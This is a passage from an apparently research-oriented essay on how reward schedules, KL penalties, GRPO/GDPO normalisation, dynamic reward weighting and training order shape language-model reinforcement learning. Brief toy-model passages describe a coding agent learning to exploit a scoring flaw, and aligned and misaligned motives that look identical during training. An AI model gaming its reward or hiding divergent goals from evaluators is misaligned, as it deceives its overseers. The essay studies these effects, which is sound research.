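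Equal scores on all the rewards are therefore stronger evidence of equal behaviour than one might expect from the four-way table of correct and short answers. Two averages left a wide range of policies open there because the table allowed any policy, whereas gradient training from a fixed start can reach only a small subset of them.

The argument fails when there are several prompts, because final scores are then averages over prompts, and a gain on one can hide a loss on another. Language-model training uses thousands of prompts that all share parameters, so the proof gives no guarantee there. It does suggest looking for an effect of the route in behaviour that some stage rewarded but the final scores omit, and in how success is spread across prompts.

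### One stage's result is the next stage's start

Research on initialisation, the state of a model when training begins, applies directly to reward schedules. When a developer switches from one reward to another, the first stage affects the second mainly by determining the model from which it starts.

Geodesic, a research group, explored this with toy models in a LessWrong post. With two equally good actions and one worse action, exact gradients favour whichever good action starts out more likely, as above. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled responses. When Geodesic simulated this with the two good actions equally likely at the start, the runs ended with quite different mixtures. An early lucky sample made one action more likely, so later samples contained more of it. The runs differed less with larger batches and lower learning rates.

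In another of the toy models, a coding agent can do a task faithfully, for an average reward of 0.8, or exploit a flaw in the scoring, for a reward of 1. If both behaviours are equally likely at the start, the agent learns to exploit the flaw. If the exploit is rare enough at the start, the agent learns the faithful method first, and a developer who stopped training there would see nothing wrong. With more training, it switches to the exploit. The starting probabilities affect which behaviour appears at a given point in training, but in this model they don't change which one the agent ends up with.

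Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, illustrate how large such delays can be with an example of three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the actions started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training came close to the best policy within about 100 iterations. When the first two probabilities were swapped, it took more than 7,000. A theorem guarantees that both runs eventually converge to the best policy, but if they were stopped after 1,000 iterations, their policies would be very different.

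The Geodesic model most relevant to hidden behaviour has two motives, one aligned and one misaligned, that produce the same actions on the training task but different actions elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two had indistinguishable learning curves but behaved differently on other tasks, so even a complete reward trajectory would not have revealed the difference. That difference came from the starting mixture rather than the route training took from it, so it would count as path dependence only if an earlier stage of the same training had produced the mixture.

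Geodesic warns that these models do not prove how language models behave. Barzdukas and colleagues offer some evidence that at least part of the mechanism carries over. They fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters equally often. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. They then applied GRPO to questions labelled A only, and the model came to behave like Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were the same apart from the label. In a 27-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on questions labelled A and fell from 44% to zero on those labelled B.

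In this experiment, reinforcement learning selected between behaviours the model already had, much as in the equations. But Alice earned more reward than Bob on the training questions, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when both earn the same reward. The researchers also deliberately built the two characters into the model, and behaviours that arise naturally may not separate so cleanly.

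### A KL penalty leaves only one best policy

When several answers are correct and earn the same reward, the reward alone does not determine which of them a model learns to give. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest, infinitely many policies get a perfect score. These include policies that always give the same correct answer and policies that spread their probability over all the correct answers.

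The KL penalty breaks the tie. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one adds a term $\lambda(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1)$ and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

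$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the reference model, with each response made more likely according to its reward. Control theorists knew this formula by 2007, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) observes that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

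This optimum is unique. Dymetman shows that the objective equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ for any policy $\pi$. The first term is constant, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so any run that reaches the maximum has the same policy, whatever path it took.

If the earlier agent with two correct answers uses its starting policy as the reference model and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy weights each correct answer's starting probability by $e^2 \approx 7.39$. The products are 2.217, 1.478 and 0.5, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.528, 0.352 and 0.119 (author's calculation). The two correct answers keep their original ratio of 3 to 2. If a developer rewarded *a* alone for a while and then both, with the penalty in place throughout, the second stage would pull the policy back to these values. The penalty limits accuracy to 88%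 at the optimum.

A fixed reference model also means that only the last stage of training determines the final policy. Suppose the first stage rewards only accuracy, the second rewards only brevity, and both run to convergence. The final policy is then the best one for brevity. Reversing the order gives a different policy but also different scores, so this isn't path dependence.

### Resetting the reference model

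Some developers update the reference model during training, as Guo and colleagues did every 400 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each stage then starts from the last one's result, so one might expect the order of rewards to matter. If every stage converges fully before the reset, it doesn't. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, sets out the formula for a step whose penalty is anchored to the policy that generated the data, and it has the same form as before. Applying it twice multiplies the exponentials:

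$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta} e^{r_2/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0\, e^{(r_1 + r_2)/\beta}$$

The sum $r_1 + r_2$ is the same in either order. With the three options and $\beta = 0.5$, one stage rewards only *a* and the other only *b* (author's calculation):

| Order | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *b* | 0.760, 0.069, 0.171 | 0.528, 0.352, 0.119 |
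| *b*, then *a* | 0.132, 0.649, 0.220 | 0.528, 0.352, 0.119 |

The policies are far apart at the halfway point and identical at the end. They also match the policy from rewarding both answers at once. (The cancellation requires each reward to keep its own $\beta$ when the order changes. If the first stage always has a weak penalty and the second a strong one, whichever reward comes first gets more weight.)

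This result depends on full convergence. If the reset happens after a fixed number of steps, it takes whatever policy training has reached by then, and the exponentials no longer multiply exactly.

### Rewards that change only the path

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a method called potential-based reward shaping can add rewards that help an agent learn without changing what it should learn. But rewarding progress directly can go wrong. In a well-known case, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

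Their solution gives every state $s$ of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds a bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount the task applies to later rewards. Imagine a programming agent that can revise its code, with the share of tests passed as the potential, zero potential at the end of the task, and no discount. If the share goes from 0 to 0.4 to 0.9 and the agent then stops, the bonuses are +0.4, +0.5 and −0.9. An agent that breaks its code and repairs it again gets +0.4, −0.4, +0.4 and −0.4. Both totals are zero. A bonus for improvements alone would have paid the second agent 0.8 for going in circles.

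In general, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total added reward depends only on the starting state. The ranking of policies, including which ones are optimal, therefore stays the same. Training can still take a very different path, because the agent gets feedback on good steps earlier.

Standard GRPO would not benefit from this shaping, because subtracting the group's mean removes any bonus whose total is the same for every response to a prompt (author's calculation). Shaping makes a difference only if the optimiser credits individual steps. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If searching and remembering are equally good, a shaping bonus for search could still affect which one the agent learns.

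### What breaks the guarantees

In practice, the KL penalty is often too weak to make the route irrelevant, although the optimum it defines is the strongest reason to think that the route shouldn't matter. The agent that first earned reward only for searching ended at 0.98 for *a* and 0.01 for *b*. Returning to the original ratio of 3 to 2 at the same accuracy would improve its objective by about 0.018 with the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, and by 0.0004 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, compared with 1 for a correct answer (author's calculation). An incentive that small would take a very long time to change the agent's behaviour and could easily get lost in sampling noise. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, and then nothing opposes the drift.

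A weak penalty also makes the optimum very sensitive to small differences in reward. If *a* earns just 0.01 more than *b*, the formula multiplies the odds of *a* over *b* by 1.02 at $\beta = 0.5$, but by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.001$ (author's calculation). *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves more generally that when the gap between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to $\beta$, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best one, despite a fixed penalty. That optimum is still unique, so the theorem doesn't by itself imply that the route matters.

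A more suggestive theorem of theirs shows that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and response length, GRPO and two of its variants will, with high probability, concentrate on a single strategy for each prompt. The theorem doesn't identify which strategy. If several earn about the same reward, early luck or an early reward could decide it, as in the three-option model.

A stronger penalty can preserve the diversity of solutions, but it can also limit how many problems the model solves. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, a coefficient of 0.3 kept diversity at about its original level, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On the MathIR task, the same coefficient limited success to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that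 instead rehearses correct solutions the model has already found. Developers who weaken the penalty to get better scores also give up the property that makes the route irrelevant. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of diversity to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove.

Uniqueness can also fail because the model can't represent the ideal policy. Dymetman built an example with 27 possible sequences of three symbols, in which a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. The policy could see only the previous symbol, so it could not produce all the valid sequences in the right proportions. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on one. When Dymetman removed the restriction so that the policy could represent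 the ideal solution, training still collapsed for small $\beta$ and missed the unique optimum, even though the gradients were exact. He attributes this to the strong pull towards valid sequences early in training.

Actual optimisers don't follow exact gradients either. They work from small samples, and many also use clipping, which limits how much a change in a response's probability can count in one update. Zhang notes that clipping biases the update, and that in large training systems the responses often come from an older version of the model. The size of these errors depends on how fast the policy is changing, which varies between reward schedules.

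Early stopping affects almost every practical run. Developers stop when scores level off or the budget runs out, and scores can level off long before the policy settles. In the three-option model, when accuracy reaches 99%, the split between search and memory is still far from its final value. Two runs can therefore have nearly the same reward but quite different policies.

The least understood complication is that a neural network's features, the ways it represents a prompt internally, change as it learns. The exact results above take as given each option's logit or the direction in which each reward pushes the model. In a network, training on accuracy first may build features that later training on brevity reuses, while the reverse order may build different ones, and some of these changes can outlast the training that caused them. No theorem here covers that case, so experiments on real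 networks are needed to measure how much of the effect of training order lasts.

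## How do rewards move during language-model training, and what changes their course?

In real training runs, rewards rarely rise together. One often climbs within the first few dozen steps while another stalls or falls. Which one moves first depends on how hard each reward is to earn, how much weight it has, and exactly how the algorithm combines the rewards into one update.

### Two totals, one advantage

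GRPO usually adds the rewards before it compares responses, which can hide how many rewards a response earned. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, who developed GDPO, illustrate this with a group of two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1.

If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the better response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean is now 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4142, so the advantages are again −0.7071 and +0.7071. Earning both rewards brings no more reinforcement than earning one. (The standard deviation here divides by $n-1$, unlike in the earlier four-response example. Dividing by $n$ would give ±1 in both cases.)

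GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. The advantages are ±0.7071 when the responses differ on one reward and ±1.4142 when they differ on both. Finally, GDPO rescales all the advantages in the batch together so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Suppose one response is correct but long, and the other is short but wrong. Each response's rewards total 1, so GRPO gives both an advantage of zero. GDPO does too, because with equal weights the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel (author's calculation). The same cancellation happens in a three-response example from Liu and colleagues, although they expect GDPO to produce non-zero advantages there.

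A simpler remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which also makes the advantages for 0 and 2 larger than those for 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues tested this on tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right output format. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each method, and averaged the results:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
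| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Removing the division left accuracy within a point of ordinary GRPO's, but it kept the format reward from moving, and the model never learned the format.

### Length first, correctness later

The mathematics experiments show more clearly how two competing rewards move during training. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for 500 steps on competition problems. A response earned one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens.

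Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, it began to decline under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

Both methods kept nearly perfect length scores to the end of training. But Liu and colleagues also recorded the longest response in each batch, and after about step 400 it grew sharply under GRPO while it kept shrinking under GDPO. The average length reward barely reflected this difference because such long responses were rare.

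The two formulas suggest a reason. Suppose half the responses in a group of 16 are correct and only one, a correct one, is too long. Its rewards total 1, the same as for a short wrong response, so GRPO gives both an advantage of −0.85. GDPO gives the long response −2.78 and a short wrong one −0.72 (author's calculation). Normalising the length reward separately magnifies failures on length once they become rare, so GDPO keeps penalising the last few long responses heavily.

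On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the GRPO model ended at 23.1% accuracy and the GDPO model at 29.4%. The original model had scored 29.8%, so neither method improved accuracy. Both did shorten responses, reducing the share over the length limit from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. The curves appear to come from one run per method, so the step at which GRPO began to decline is less certain than the early shift towards short responses.

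### Why one reward falls while another rises

Lu and Jiang derived a simple condition for whether the next update will raise a given reward. Let $R$ be the weighted total. For a small update of size $\eta$, the average of reward $m$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \bar r_m \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, R)\big]$$

The covariance runs over the responses that the current policy would write to a prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages it over prompts. It is positive if responses with a higher total also tend to score higher on reward $m$. For a weighted sum, it splits into one part per reward:

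$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, R) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

A heavily weighted reward can therefore drag down another if the two are negatively related among the responses the model currently writes.

Recall models A and B, which both scored 0.6 on correctness and 0.6 on brevity. A's correct responses were always short, while B's were mostly long. Suppose each model gives its mix of responses on every prompt, and brevity has twice the weight of correctness. The covariances are then as follows (author's calculation):

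| | Correctness with the total | Brevity with the total |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.24 + 2 × 0.24 = 0.72 | 0.24 + 2 × 0.24 = 0.72 |
| Model B | 0.24 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.08 | −0.16 + 2 × 0.24 = 0.32 |

Two models with the same accuracy and brevity scores can change differently, even when they are trained on the same rewards, weighted the same way. The next update might make both models briefer, but one more accurate and the other less accurate. So a developer can't predict the rest of a reward trajectory from the current scores alone.

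The law doesn't fully explain why correctness dipped in the mathematics runs, though. The two rewards had equal weight there, so a correct response always totalled at least 1 and a wrong one at most 1. The covariance between correctness and the total therefore can't be negative, even after GRPO's or GDPO's normalisation (author's calculation), so under this law correctness should never have fallen.

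A network shares its parameters across prompts, but the law treats the probabilities for each prompt as if training could adjust them independently. On a hard problem, all 16 sampled answers may be wrong, and then the responses differ only in length, so the update only teaches the model to be brief. If shorter reasoning spreads to problems that need long reasoning, correctness there will fall. This would be the same kind of conflict through a shared parameter as in the ray-interference model.

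In Lu and Jiang's own experiments, the law allows accuracy to fall. They trained on accuracy, conciseness and clarity with nearly equal weights, so a wrong response that was short and clear scored higher than a correct one that was neither. They tried several established methods for combining rewards, and on some models every method improved some rewards at the expense of others. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, however, improved on all three rewards with the same methods.

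They attribute this difference between models partly to how much probability the model already gives to the best response, and partly to how its parameters affect its outputs. The mathematics behind this explanation assumes that each prompt has a single best response, which is rarely true of language tasks. But the experiments are a good reason not to expect one reward schedule to produce the same trajectory in every model.

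### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Moderately reducing the weight on length, an obvious fix if length crowds out correctness, had little effect in Liu and colleagues' tests on the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for length. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-length responses on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and a lower weight didn't reliably mean longer responses. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They argue that length is so much easier to earn than correctness that its weight has to be very small to compensate.

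Another reason is the way GRPO computes advantages. If every answer in a group is wrong, the short ones receive a total reward of $w$ and the long ones 0, where $w$ is the weight on length. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $w$, so in these groups, where length is the only thing to learn, a weight of 0.25 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1 (author's calculation). These runs also used dynamic sampling, which replaces uninformative groups and may have removed some of these. Under GDPO the weight does affect the advantages, but nothing opposes the length reward in such a group, and training with a smaller weight presumably still had time to reach the limit in 500 steps.

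Liu and colleagues then paid the length reward only for correct answers, which is a stricter relative of Verma's correctness gate. A short wrong answer now earns nothing, so a group of wrong answers no longer teaches brevity. The early course of training changed as one would expect. The model no longer rushed to fill the length reward, and correctness dipped only slightly before recovering. The results on AIME changed too:

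| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditioned reward, the weights also began to work as intended, and lowering them from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses.

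The score rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with the gentler start, but the share of over-length responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The extra reasoning on hard problems could explain the gain by itself. On the easier MATH benchmark, where the model rarely needs more than 4,000 tokens after training, both GDPO versions scored 93.9%. A developer who tested only on MATH would have seen almost no difference between them.

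### Does separate normalisation work elsewhere?

In later comparisons, GDPO's lead is smaller and less consistent. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained programming models on seven rewards at once. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO scored within 0.2 points of GRPO at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and 1.6 points higher at 7 billion. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) returned to tool calling and found GDPO 1.3 points ahead at 1.5 billion parameters but 0.7 points behind at 3 billion.

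Hu and colleagues argue that the standard deviation of the total reward, which GDPO drops, contains useful information. The total's variance is the sum of the individual rewards' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. If two rewards each have a variance of 0.25 and are perfectly correlated, their total has a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, it is 0.71. Because GRPO divides by this standard deviation, a response that beats the group's average by the same amount gets an advantage about 1.4 times as large in the independent case. The size of GRPO's updates therefore changes during training as the correlation between the rewards changes, even if the reward weights stay fixed.

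A reward with a large numerical range can dominate this mechanism. In one of their examples, one of the three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance. Their alternative, CorrGRPO, replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO.

Verma reports that the per-reward idea failed on his search agent. He tested his own version, which he calls GDPO but distinguishes from NVIDIA's method of the same name, in the four runs where the number of turns became erratic before the reward fell. A plain variant with all five reward components failed. A variant built around components for search strategy crashed, and the same variant with a gate added ran out of memory at about step 213. The last variant, which budgeted how much each component could contribute, had learned nothing by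 about step 250. None beat his earlier run, which used a single gated total and Clip-Cov.

His main explanation is that the components are correlated. An agent that searches well also grounds its answers better and costs more, so the separately normalised signals conflict. This makes sense for grounding and cost, because the reward subtracts cost, but correctness and grounding would reinforce each other. He also mentions dilution, which seems more convincing. Normalisation puts all five components on the same scale, so correctness no longer dominates the total.

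He and colleagues describe a related problem. When nearly all responses earn about the same on some reward, the small differences that remain are mostly due to chance, but normalising each reward separately magnifies them to the size of real differences. In an example with four responses, fluctuations of 0.05 in one reward become ±1.41 and reverse the ranking of two responses. The same magnification probably helped in the mathematics runs, where the rare failures on length were real.

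Verma overstates his four runs in calling them a clean negative result, because two ended in a crash or a memory error and he has no best score for the plain version. The runs are still a useful warning that separate normalisation can make training worse, particularly when most of the rewards are secondary to one that matters.

### Changing the weights during training

With fixed weights, a reward counts as much after the model has learned it as it did before. Several methods therefore adjust the weights during training, and they differ mainly in what they measure to set them.

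Lu and colleagues measure gradients. The gradient of a reward, $\nabla J_i$, is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise that reward fastest. Their rule updates each weight as follows:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\tau I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\tau I_k}}, \qquad I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k$$

Here $\tau$ sets how quickly the weights change. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large, which suggests there is still much to learn, or if its gradient points the same way as those of the other rewards.

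During Qwen3-8B's training on mathematics, the weight for conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, with most of the difference going to accuracy. With these changing weights under GRPO, the best checkpoints averaged 0.836 on accuracy and 650 tokens per response. Fixed weights favouring accuracy also gave 0.836, but with 831 tokens. Responses became shorter even though the weight for conciseness fell, so the weights alone are a poor guide to a run's outcome.

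Their other rule keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the total reward by a number between 0.5 and 2. The multiplier is larger when the latest checkpoint improves on the best trade-offs found so far. But under GRPO, multiplying every total reward in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged (author's calculation). If the code follows the published algorithm, the rule should therefore have no effect in the GRPO runs.

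The results in those runs nevertheless changed. With weights favouring accuracy, average accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and responses became 82 tokens shorter. With weights favouring efficiency, responses became 81 tokens longer. The most likely explanation is ordinary variation between runs.

SAW, the method of He and colleagues, avoids gradients and looks only at how much each reward varies within the batch:

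$$w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } r_k}{\text{mean of } r_k}$$

For a reward that is either 0 or 1, this coefficient of variation is 3 when 10% of responses earn the reward, 1 when half do, and 0.33 when 90% do (author's calculation). The rule therefore moves weight away from rewards that the model earns almost every time.

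In the tool-calling runs with fixed weights, the correctness reward levelled off by about step 25 to 30, and only then did the format reward begin to rise rapidly. Correctness probably dominated the total because it ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, which may explain why format rose later even though one might expect it to be easier. With SAW, the correctness reward followed nearly the same course, but the format reward reached its plateau noticeably earlier.

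The effect on final accuracy was smaller. With GRPO, SAW raised it from 32.55% to 33.53% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.27% to 36.35% on the 3-billion-parameter model. These are averages over four evaluations of each model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. SAW's clearest advantage is that it added less than 3% to the time per training step, whereas the gradient rule added between 159% and 189%.

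He and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation. The rule needs a positive mean, so they had to shift the correctness reward upwards, which lowered its weight although the task stayed the same.

Other methods measure performance directly. *Mitigating Short Board Effect via Dynamic Reward Balancing in Multi-reward LLM Optimization* describes DRBO, which measures each metric, raises the weights of the weaker ones and continues training. The paper reports better and more balanced performance on writing with citations and on shopping conversations. Lu and Jiang's CTWA applies their covariance law instead. It tracks the covariance between each reward and the update, and raises a reward's weight when the running average of that covariance drops below a target. They set the target to 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for conciseness and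 clarity, and the weight on accuracy grew much faster than the other two. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, CTWA reached the highest accuracy of the methods they compared.

These rules can move a reward's weight in opposite directions. If no response in a batch earns a particular reward, DRBO would raise its weight because performance is poor, while SAW would set its weight to zero because the reward doesn't vary. Neither change helps GRPO then, since a reward that is the same for every response doesn't affect the advantages. The rules matter once a few responses succeed, and SAW then gives the reward a very large weight.

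### Training in stages

A developer can also plan in advance the order in which to emphasise rewards. *DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, 2026) does this for programming, where a program must parse before it can run and run before it can pass any tests. It uses four rewards: valid syntax, successful execution, the share of tests passed, and structural similarity to a reference solution. The share of tests passed has full weight throughout. Syntax also has full weight in the first stage, execution in the second and structure in the third, while the remaining rewards have reduced weight.

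The reduced weight equals the batch's average score on the stage's main reward, which is syntax in the first stage, execution in the second and tests passed in the third. Training moves to the next stage when progress stalls. After at least 12 checks on held-out problems, the method fits a straight line to the last eight results and tests whether it slopes upwards. If it finds no upward slope at two checks in a row, training returns to the current stage's best checkpoint and starts the next stage from there. For Qwen3-8B, the switches typically came at about steps 140 and 280.

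Wang and colleagues compared this with two simpler schedules that used the same four rewards, the same optimiser and the same training budget. The table gives averages over three seeds:

| Schedule | Problems solved | Valid syntax | Runs without error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards from the start | 49.1% | 91.5% | 80.8% | 0.64 |
| Stages of fixed length | 49.6% | 92.1% | 81.9% | 0.66 |
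| Stages that end when progress stalls | 50.3% | 92.8% | 82.7% | 0.68 |

This is better evidence about reward schedules than most, because the reward functions are the same in every row. The gain of 1.2 points over the fixed sum is also large compared with the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Still, the order of the rewards may not have produced the gain. Qwen3-8B already wrote valid syntax 88% of the time before training. If it did about as well on the training problems, the reduced weight in the first stage was close to 0.9, so that stage was almost the same as adding all four rewards. Returning to the best checkpoint before each new stage could explain part of the improvement.

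In the first stage, the method also gives more weight to tokens the model is confident about, and in the last stage to tokens it is unsure about. Reversing this order, with the same reward schedule, reduced the share of problems solved from 50.3% to 49.2%. This drop is nearly as large as the difference between the staged schedule and the fixed sum.

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, trained models to answer health questions, rewarding only one class of grading criteria at each stage. The five classes were accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. With the same number of updates and five seeds, training on one class at a time beat training on a weighted sum at all four model sizes. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 0.716 compared with 0.690.

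Their explanation is that averaging the classes smooths out differences between responses. On Qwen3-4B, the variance within a group was 0.10 for the weighted sum and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the individual classes. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a smaller spread doesn't by itself mean smaller advantages. Training on one class at a time may instead help because an easy class can no longer compensate for a hard one.

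Lan and colleagues also tried three orders of the five classes, and the scores differed visibly. They therefore searched for a good order by adding a procedure that chooses the next class according to performance. The differences are direct evidence that the order of rewards can affect the result, but only as measured by the scores. A class trained last may also score better simply because no later training undoes its gains.

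### Better scores by another route

Developers designed these methods to improve final scores, and a method that does so can't isolate the effect of the reward trajectory. Wang and colleagues' staged model solved more problems than the fixed-sum model, wrote valid programs more often, and produced code closer to the reference solutions. If the two models also differed in some behaviour that no reward measured, such as how they handle an ambiguous request, the cause could be either the order of the rewards or the higher scores. Conditioned rewards and new forms of normalisation also share the drawback of Verma's gate, because they change what training reinforces as well as when.

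He and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models by GRPO with fixed weights and with SAW, and the two happened to finish within 0.25 percentage points of each other on overall accuracy and on all three parts of the benchmark. The weights had followed different courses during training, and at the smaller model size the format reward had risen at clearly different times. But SAW's weights could also differ from the fixed ones at the end of training, so the two runs may have finished with different objectives. The comparison covered only accuracy and training time, so it doesn't show whether the two models would behave differently in other ways.

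## Does the order of training change the result?

Training on one subject at a time is the simplest reward schedule to reverse. Each subject has its own reward for correct answers, which has full weight during that subject's stage and none during the others. The prompts change along with the reward, so these experiments isolate the reward's effect less well than ones that change only the reward weights. Reversing the stages substantially changed the final scores of at least one small model. Other experiments found little conflict between subjects, but they did not reverse the order.

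### Mathematics before science, and the reverse

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no SFT, on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 problems in each domain. The science questions were multiple-choice, and the logic problems asked which characters in a story always lie and which always tell the truth.

Training used GRPO with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. The main text reports 15 passes through the problems, but the published configuration lists six. At 256 problems per step, 15 passes would take about 290 steps and six would take about 120 (author's calculation).

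The researchers tested mathematics on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, and science on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions:

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 82.8% | – |
| Science only | – | 38.3% |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% |

Both two-stage models trained on the same problems, but the one that started with science finished 5.5 points lower on mathematics and 15.4 points lower on science. Mixed training, which uses both subjects throughout, avoided most of this drop but did worse than mathematics followed by science.

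### Forgetting is only part of the effect

The low science score in the last row is mostly due to forgetting. The model would have scored about 38% after its science stage, and mathematics training then lowered the score to 25%.

After the same mathematics training, the original model scored 82.8% in mathematics but the science-trained model scored only 77.8%. Mathematics came last, so no later training could have caused the model to forget it. The science stage must therefore have made the model learn less mathematics, or learn it more slowly.

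The experiments with three domains show this effect on later learning more clearly:

| Order | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.6% | 35.9% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8% | 38.0% | 75.9% |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.0% | 29.3% | 81.7% |
| Science, logic, mathematics | 78.0% | 30.4% | 76.2% |
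| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

Logic scored lowest when it was trained last, whereas it would have scored highest there if forgetting were the main problem. Its average score was 84.5% when it came first, 79.6% in the middle and 69.9% at the end (author's calculation), while a model trained on logic alone scored 88.1%. The model in the first row kept nearly all its logic performance through two further stages, while the model in the sixth row had just finished logic training and was still 24 points below the logic-only model.

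That 63.8% is hard to predict from the two-domain results. Training on science before logic lowered the score by 7.6 points and training on mathematics before logic lowered it by 0.3, which might suggest a combined loss of about eight points. The two earlier stages may interact, or this may have been an unlucky run.

Yang and colleagues don't explain why any of this happens, but they suggest it might depend on the pretraining data, how much knowledge the domains share, or the optimisation itself.

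The answer format may partly explain the science result. Before training, the model scored between 8% and 11% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. If so, some of the gain from science training came from learning to finish with a valid choice. Mathematics problems require a number or an expression, so a later mathematics stage could undo that habit without affecting the model's knowledge of science. Counting the unusable answers would test this.

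### Could it be chance?

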